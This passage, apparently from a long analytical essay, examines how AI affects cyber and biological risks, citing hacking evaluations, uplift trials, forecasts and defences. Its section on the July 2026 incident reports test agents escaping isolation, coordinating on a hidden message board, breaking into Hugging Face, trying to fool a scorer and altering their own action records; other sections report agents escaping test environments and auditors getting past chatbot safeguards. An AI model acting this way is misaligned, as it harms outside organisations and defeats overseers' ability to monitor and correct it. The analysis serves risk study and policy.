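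Some writers doubt that technology shifts the balance much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that deaths in conflict show no clear long-term trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that these deaths do not measure the balance. This seems right, because if attacks became easier, states might spend more on defence or avoid provoking each other, and deaths might stay level although everyone was less secure. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a massive shift to old predictions that oil would run out and civilisation would collapse. The comparison is a useful reminder that people adapt, but it doesn't show how long that would take.

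### How AI systems perform in hacking tests

AISI estimates time horizons for hacking, as METR does for software work. A model's horizon is the longest task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Horizons would grow nearly threefold each year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

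Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a faster trend or a single jump. The test also had few tasks left that could challenge them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text each model could process per task, which makes older and newer models comparable but understates what they can do.

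Real intrusions require many steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI later used to measure how far open models lag. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An early version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, as did GPT-5.5, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. That later version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

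Neither range had anyone defending it. Sceptics relied heavily on this, and AISI responded by building harder ranges. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and had no deliberately planted way in. American security specialists helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours at a cost of $168.

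These results are impressive, but the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching them, and some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the range's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, AISI notes that a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' performance, and Haigh thinks that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

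*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar jump between the two generations of OpenAI models. Of 226 challenges built on real systems, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so its testing was less independent than AISI's.

### The "Critical" designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, ranks "Critical" above "High". According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber if it can find zero days and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In its safety overview, OpenAI (2026) called Astra its first model to reach that level.

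OpenAI's evidence includes a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. A model might have seen such flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that developers had disclosed more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it. These are the company's own measurements, but a company gains little commercially by declaring its product dangerous enough to need restrictions.

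The results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one ordinary customers use. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI had announced a trusted-access programme for security professionals in late 2025, after its models' score on one set of hacking challenges rose from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. The programme is meant to let defenders search for flaws with the strongest models before attackers have equally good ones. In terms of the table above, this lets the defender's effort grow first. The head start lasts only as long as open models lag behind and nobody steals the restricted one.

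### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The incident began during an ordinary safety test in which OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that drove most of what followed. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents, copies of a model that can take actions on a computer, were supposed to work alone in isolated environments without internet access.

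The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that almost never gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that tried riskier methods the longer they worked. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate. In May, during training, one of them left a note in a shared storage system, asking other agents for a missing file. Later agents found that they could use the system as a message board and as a route to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later had to respond did not learn how significant it was. At the beginning of July, the agents' activity caused the storage system to fail. Security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing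 the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

On 10 July an agent found passwords for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared 14 of them. Over the next two days the agents used several previously unknown flaws to run their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained some private data and credentials for other internal systems, and gained administrator-level control of parts of the company's infrastructure. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

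METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, investigated the period from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents divided up the work and sometimes got in each other's way. One paused after noting that attacking an outside company was not part of its task. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

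METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding the board. They spent most of their effort trying to convince the scorer that they had solved the tasks properly, and many also altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so this effort was pointless.

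Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with its own AI monitoring, closed the flaws and announced the attack on 16 July. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole operation, but that it didn't know which model was used. It found no sign that the attackers had altered its public models or datasets. An alert about unusual activity finally prompted OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

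OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It shows that agents without human direction can break into a real company with a security team, which tests on simulated networks could not show. But the agents had unusual amounts of computing power and fewer safeguards than a public product, and the damage was modest. The incident is also strong evidence about oversight, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments.

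### Other intrusions in 2026

METR had already documented dozens of incidents smaller than OpenAI's across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in a routine hacking test that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI is a government body set up to study such risks, so its incident suggests that the cause was not just carelessness at one company.

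Criminals have also begun to use AI agents deliberately. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that connects AI models to hacking software. Its author published it in July for authorised security testing, and attackers had adopted it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reported that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also listed a campaign aimed at more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this is the number the attackers tried to reach, not the number they broke into.

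Most of the attackers used cheap Chinese models, so they did not need a model as strong as Astra. The author removed the original tool from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies still circulate. The FBI thinks the tool lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and lets small groups run several at once. It also produces noisy traffic that can set off alarms, but this helps defenders only if someone responds within three hours.

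### What defenders gain

Hugging Face's analysts used AI agents to study more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, finishing in hours what would usually have taken days. But safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders studying an attack from attackers preparing one. The company switched to the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but the safeguards had already slowed its emergency response. Trusted access solves this problem only for defenders who have registered in advance.

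Searching for weaknesses is also becoming cheap. AISI used AI models to examine its own cloud systems, and one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. That search cost less than £150, and model fees for the whole project came to under £1,000. The attack required five steps, and AISI thinks routine checks would probably have missed it. A small organisation that cannot afford a team of experts might pay £150 for such a search, though it would still need someone to fix any weaknesses found.

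### Why cyberattacks have rarely decided wars

Sceptics can point to a long record of cyberattacks that did less than people predicted. Ukraine since 2022 is the main test, because Russia had skilled hackers, years of experience in Ukrainian networks and strong reasons to use both. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukraine's forces and many civilians relied on. In April 2022 Ukrainian specialists stopped an attempt to cut the power to a large area. In December 2023 an attack shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, cutting off about 24 million customers, many of them for days. None of these attacks came close to deciding the war, and missiles and drones did far more damage to Ukraine's power grid than hackers did.

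Several explanations fit this record, and AI affects them differently. Serious cyberattacks used to take rare specialists months of work, much of which AI can do. Ukraine also had years to prepare and help from foreign technology companies. A country without those advantages might do worse, especially against an attacker with thousands of AI agents. But even with AI, hacking will remain an unreliable way to destroy something that a missile can hit.

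Ukraine is a poor guide to rivalry between nuclear powers for the same reason. China could not bomb American power stations without risking nuclear war, so hacking them might look like a safer way to apply pressure, particularly if China could deny responsibility. The outcome would be much less certain than in Ukraine, because no state has yet tried a cyber campaign on that scale against another nuclear power.

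Even a lasting advantage for hackers might not make war more likely. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, but hackers cannot occupy territory. The political scientist Erik Gartzke, cited by Garfinkel and Dafoe, argues that strong cyber offence can even support defence on the ground. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a mathematical model of two states to show that an intermediate advantage for attackers can be worse than a large one, because in the intermediate case states arm heavily and still fight big wars.

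### Doubt about command networks

The greatest danger of hacking between nuclear powers is probably that it could make leaders less confident in the networks through which they receive warnings and send orders. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could threaten these networks but could also improve cybersecurity. Nuclear command systems are harder to reach than company networks because they are isolated from the internet, and the United States still used eight-inch floppy disks in one of them until 2019. Isolation is not complete protection, though, since Stuxnet reached an Iranian plant cut off from the internet.

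States usually protect a nuclear launch order by sending it through several channels. Suppose there are three, each with a 95 per cent chance of working. If failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. Now suppose technicians find an intruder in the system, and advisers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the intruder has sabotaged software that all three channels share. The chance of total failure is then about one in ten. The intruder may only have read files. In calm times the government could inspect and replace the software, but in a crisis a leader might decide to use the weapons while the channels still worked.

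Espionage and preparation for an attack look much the same to the victim, because both begin with secret access. A government has good reasons to spy on a rival's nuclear network, such as checking that the rival is not about to launch. However, the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 said that a major non-nuclear attack on US warning or command systems might justify a nuclear response, and Russia's published policy contains a similar condition. Such threats may deter sabotage, but a spy discovered and mistaken for a saboteur could provoke a nuclear response.

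Hackers also have a reason to act early. A missile stays useful for decades, but secret access to a network disappears when the defender finds it or updates the software. A state that had broken into its rival's air defences might use that access in the first hours of a crisis for fear of losing it. If defenders searched faster, attackers would lose access sooner. This would eventually leave attackers with less to use, but until then it would give them more reason to hurry. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish this advantage of moving first from the offence-defence balance. In a nuclear crisis, the advantage of moving first may matter more than the balance.

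### Who is responsible

Retaliation requires knowing who attacked. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew within days that AI agents had broken in, but on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unidentified attacker. A president with 15 minutes to decide whether a blinded satellite means war could not wait that long.

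With AI agents, the government or company responsible for an attack may not know it is responsible, a possibility diplomats have rarely had to consider. Suppose that in July an American laboratory's agents had entered a Chinese military network instead of Hugging Face's. The United States would have sincerely denied involvement, while China would have seen a large, skilled operation coming from American computers. A few days later the United States would have had to admit that the intruders were American, making its next denial harder to believe. A third party could exploit the same confusion by making its attack look American or Chinese.

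The national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that AI would speed up decisions and make it politically easier to go to war. Both concerns apply strongly to hacking, which puts no soldiers at risk and gives leaders time to reconsider only if they insist on it. The United States and China could promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command networks. Neither could verify that the other was keeping the promise, but a discovered intrusion would then be a clear violation instead of normal spying, so both would have more reason to keep their agencies out.

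It would also help if those responsible for AI agents quickly admitted what the agents had done, as OpenAI did when it told Hugging Face soon after discovering its own agents' actions. Governments could agree to do the same for one another, which would extend to software a rule that Horowitz proposes for autonomous weapons. The rule would work only if AI companies kept records of what their agents did and monitored the agents closely enough to notice such incidents within hours. In July, OpenAI's agents had been altering some of these records.

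## Biological weapons and the spread of dangerous skills

Once a contagious disease is spreading, nobody can lock it out the way Hugging Face locked out the agents that had entered its network, which stopped the harm. A chemical weapon does harm only around the place where it is released. Biology is therefore the main worry for anyone who thinks that WMDs could pass from states to small groups.

Biological weapons are also hard to control at the source. Inspectors can monitor uranium because few plants produce it, but thousands of hospitals, universities and drug companies own the equipment a biological attacker would need and use it for legitimate work. Deterrence helps little, because an attacker can disappear before anyone falls ill. The necessary skill has stayed scarce, but if AI supplies it, biology comes closer than any existing technology to Bostrom's imagined "easy nukes".

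Terrorists and criminals have killed only a handful of people with biological weapons in the past half-century, and none of them has started a deadly epidemic. Either very few people want to carry out such attacks or the attacks are very difficult, and AI affects motive and difficulty differently.

### What uplift means

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's or group's ability to cause harm, compared with the other tools available to them. An uplift figure means little without a stated baseline, user and task.

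Most experiments use the internet as the baseline. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte scored the plans. The institute did not credit any of the six other developers it examined with such a trial, although OpenAI had studied GPT-4 with 100 participants.

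A developer can also compare a new model with its predecessor, but this can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive models raised its users' chance of success by 10 per cent over the previous model, no single release would look dangerous, but users of the tenth would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first. Investigators of real crimes have no control group, so they need a different measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) compares the harm an offender caused using AI with the harm they would have caused without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth.

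How much AI helps depends on the user and the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the evidence by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they ask better questions and notice more mistakes. Experts mostly benefit by working faster. A successful experiment takes much more than a good plan, and the review concludes that AI has so far helped much more with computer work than with laboratory work.

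### Risk as a product

The expected number of deaths from biological attacks in a year is roughly the number of people who would attack if they could, multiplied by the share of them who gain the ability, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the number of people a successful attack kills.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, uses test results, historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk of an attack. It supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a fairly complex pathogen, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

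The table uses invented values for the first three factors, chosen to reproduce GovAI's totals.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would attack if able | 100 | 100 | Little direct effect |
| Share who gain the ability | 0.1% | 0.5% | Explains methods and helps users correct mistakes |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.5% | 2% | Improves planning, but may also help police and health services |
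| Deaths if it succeeds | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | Design tools could raise it, and better medicine could lower it |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,100 | 14,000 | |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. Masks that halved the deaths from an epidemic would therefore reduce the risk as much as a safeguard that kept half of would-be attackers from learning anything.

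One weakness of the product is that its factors are not independent. People who want to kill at random are rarely trained biologists, and averages hide the few who are both, who account for much of the danger. AI could matter most by giving skills to people who already have the motive, a group on which nobody has good data. The number of people with the motive can also change. Most violent groups prefer weapons they know, such as guns and bombs, but some might reconsider if a pathogen seemed within reach.

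### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over ten years, these rates imply a 3 per cent and a 14 per cent chance of such an epidemic.

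The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the comparison, models had already done so. The specialists were therefore wrong by years about the part of the question that could be checked. This does not mean that the risk has risen to 1.5 per cent, because the experts were judging several hypothetical abilities and may have assumed that a model good enough to pass the test would also be good at helping people in the laboratory.

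The estimates deserve only modest trust. No such attack has ever happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting one, and the question's wording also covers an accidental leak from a laboratory. GovAI's similar figures also rest partly on expert judgement, so they are not independent confirmation. In an earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022 before ChatGPT was released and described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both experts and superforecasters thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe.

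### Tests on a computer

The best-known measure of a model's practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, a set of 279 questions about problems in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model at the time answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions from their own areas of expertise. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it measures related knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

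Newer scores are hard to compare with these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results only for text-only questions, which leaves out 172 of the 279. According to the same report, the human scores on a related test of work with dangerous pathogens come from experts who answered only questions in their own field. A model that beats those experts has shown very broad knowledge, but it hasn't beaten the best specialist on every question.

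Studies of people using AI give mixed results. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 found at most a slight, statistically insignificant benefit over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. A 2026 study of eight kinds of computer-based task, also cited by Chan and colleagues, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different tasks, so their results can't be read as a trend.

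### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence about physical laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading language models, with no biological safeguards switched on, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks without instruction from staff. Three of the tasks modelled the core steps in producing a virus, using a harmless one. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

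| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, one of the three core tasks: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial did not show that AI helped people finish the core tasks, and almost everybody in both groups failed. But with only nine successes, it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, which suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. The AI group was also ahead at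 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that it got further before failing.

This result weakens GovAI's scenario without ruling it out. On the core tasks, the data are compatible with AI users succeeding at anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate of the internet-only group. At the top of that range, about 17 per cent of AI users would have succeeded, 11 points more than the internet-only group and slightly above the 10-point rise GovAI assumed. The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker, because Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks.

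The failures are less reassuring about newer models. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing the right genetic material, but developers can train away such errors of knowledge. Participants also used the models less well than an expert would have, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the much stronger models of 2026, and this is the largest gap in the evidence.

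### Tacit knowledge and Aum Shinrikyo

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, offered an explanation for such failures in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), written long before language models could help. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write it down. A weapons programme also needs a team whose members share what they learn, which secrecy prevents. In her account, even the Soviet Union, with enormous resources and complete documents, struggled to move production from one plant to another without sending experienced staff.

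Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, is the standard example in the argument that a lone amateur with a chatbot will fail to carry out a biological attack, because even a much better equipped group failed. The cult had a great deal of money, members with scientific training and several years to work on biological weapons before the subway attack. It sprayed germs in Tokyo in 1993, but the strain was harmless and nobody died. Its chemical attacks did kill people, though far fewer than its leaders had hoped.

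AI could weaken parts of this argument. A well-informed AI adviser might have noticed some of the cult's scientific errors, and it would be available at any hour and never inform the police. Aum's members also worked in fear of a leader who did not welcome bad news. AI cannot repair an organisation like that, but it might let three people do what used to take thirty, and a smaller group is easier to coordinate and less likely to be betrayed. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that argues the barrier of tacit knowledge has been overstated. It found that current models can accurately guide a user through the kind of laboratory work that Hong and colleagues tested, but a novice may still fail when following accurate guidance.

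The trial offers some evidence on each side. Growing cells is a delicate skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Tacit knowledge is evidently easier to acquire than some experts assumed, at least for that task. But most participants failed at the full sequence after eight weeks of half-time work, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that mastering one skill is not enough to build a programme.

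Automation may weaken the skill barrier more than advice does, because people don't need dexterous hands to direct a robot. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. In another, a two-armed robot controlled by AI agents grew cells about as well as people do. Such machines are still expensive, and somebody has to load, clean and repair them. Firms that rent out automated laboratories can also check who their customers are. For the next few years, robots will probably help well-funded groups first, whereas the fear about chatbots is mainly that they will help people with few resources.

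### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against such misuse with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described the step as a precaution. It now treats several models as having CB-1 abilities.

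Anthropic says that no released model has reached CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders, agrees about Anthropic's strongest model of September 2026, but criticises how the company reached that conclusion. The decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked third parties to check this part of its assessment, as it had for other risks. They estimate that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model may be better than its score suggests.

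Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which teams used the model to write research proposals within 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no proposal scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the originality of its ideas. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would count as crossing it. The objection is serious because the time saving nearly doubled between two models released about seven weeks apart, and a company without a fixed criterion could go on calling each increase modest. Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so verdicts from before and after the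 change may not be comparable.

The company relies on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the public version of the model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, while vetted scientists can apply for the unrestricted version. These limits hinder ordinary researchers, and the protection has had gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

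Chatbot filters also do not cover many of the AI tools used in biology. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, many of them specialised programs that design proteins or genes. Of the tools the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open. The developers of one such tool excluded data on viruses that infect people from its training, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training it further.

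In November 2026 several news outlets reported that US federal agents had got help from chatbots in planning mass-casualty attacks. The reports were broadly accurate, but the agents were auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, who had posed as ordinary users, according to Dille (2026), *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, published on 18 November. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the four plans were for bombings meant to kill many people, and two were for damaging the power grid to cause economic harm, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. None involved biology. The companies replied that the tests, carried out in the spring, had used older versions and that they had since strengthened their safeguards,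 according to Vesti.bg's *Тревога в САЩ*. The GAO's work is good evidence that a patient user could get around safeguards in early 2026, but it is not evidence on whether a chatbot can make up for missing laboratory skill.

### States and insiders

Governments can hire experts, build laboratories and keep a team together for decades, so they don't face the barriers that stopped Aum. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give governments a smaller relative uplift than it gives amateurs, because governments start from a higher level, but they add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. For example, tripling a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent would add 0.2 percentage points, while raising a state laboratory's chance by a fifth, from 50 to 60 per cent, would add ten.

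The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme after signing it. Fear of retaliation restrains states more, as does the risk that a contagious disease will spread back to the country that released it. AI could weaken that second restraint if it helped a government protect its own population in advance. Outsiders would struggle to tell such preparations from ordinary public health work.

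In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, called the scientists "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic's own wording is more cautious, which matters because the same research can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic says the misuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its weaker families of models, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. State programmes may therefore gain from AI well before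 any model reaches CB-2.

An insider, such as a scientist with legitimate access to a dangerous pathogen, could carry out an attack without a government's backing or much help from AI. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although an independent panel found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can bypass the checks that stop outsiders. Better laboratory security would do much more to stop them than safeguards on AI models, which would have little effect.

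### Defences and the time they take

Defences act on different factors in the product. Screening makes it harder to gain the ability to attack, and surveillance and vaccines limit deaths. Clean air and masks also limit deaths, and they can stop an outbreak before it takes hold, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The times below are rough estimates for a rich country that starts with little in place.

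| Defence | What it does | Time to deploy | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Checks customers and compares orders with known dangers | Months for software, years for binding rules in many countries | Recognising disguised orders |
| Pathogen surveillance | Finds unusual germs in patients, travellers and sewage | A few years | Analysing genetic data |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Inactivate germs in the air of occupied rooms | Many years, because of the number of buildings | Safety research, but little of the installation |
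| Protective masks | Keep essential workers safe and at work | Days from a stockpile, many months without one | Little |
| Vaccines | Make people immune to a particular germ | About a year to the first doses at best, longer for everyone | Design, and perhaps parts of the trials |

Companies that make DNA to order are a natural place for a check, because a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes the physical molecule. Many already screen orders voluntarily. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, mandatory screening together with safeguards on AI models lowered the median estimate of yearly risk from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent, close to its original level. However, screening software has mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can now produce designs that work the same way but look quite different. Screening also cannot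 stop someone who already has a laboratory and a sample, and open models lack the safeguards assumed in the survey once users remove them.

Surveillance is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak two weeks sooner means that about 25 times fewer people have caught the disease when the response begins. The technology exists, but it takes time to pay for laboratories, set up regular sampling and agree on who acts when an alarm sounds, and officials who wait two weeks to believe a warning lose most of the benefit of getting it early.

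Vaccines show most clearly why faster research may not be enough. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on trials and preparing factories, and instant design would have saved less than 1 per cent of it. AI might shorten trials somewhat, and governments could approve the general method in advance so that each new vaccine needs fewer tests, but immune systems will still take weeks to respond.

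Masks and lamps avoid this problem because they work against nearly any airborne germ, including new ones, so a government does not have to know what an attacker will use. A stockpile of masks is also cheap by military standards. At an assumed $30 per reusable mask, equipping 30 million essential workers would cost $900 million. Far-ultraviolet lamps are a less certain investment because researchers still have to establish how well they work in ordinary buildings and whether years of exposure are harmful. Owners of schools and offices also have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits everyone else, which is Nielsen's point about markets.

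Whether these defences can keep pace depends mostly on when governments begin. If open models trail the best closed ones in biology by four to seven months, as AISI found they do in hacking, a government that waits until a closed model shows a dangerous ability will have time to update its screening software and hand out masks it already owns, but not to build a surveillance network or make a new vaccine. A technology explosion would leave defences further behind, because it would speed up designs and advice far more than clinical trials and the fitting of lamps. Doctors also cannot search the human body for weaknesses and repair them in advance, as a software company can eventually do with nearly all of its program's flaws. The best answer is to install the general defences early. The laboratory trial suggests there was still time to do so in 2025, but it can't show how much time is left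 with the models of late 2026.

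## Weapons of mass destruction that do not yet exist

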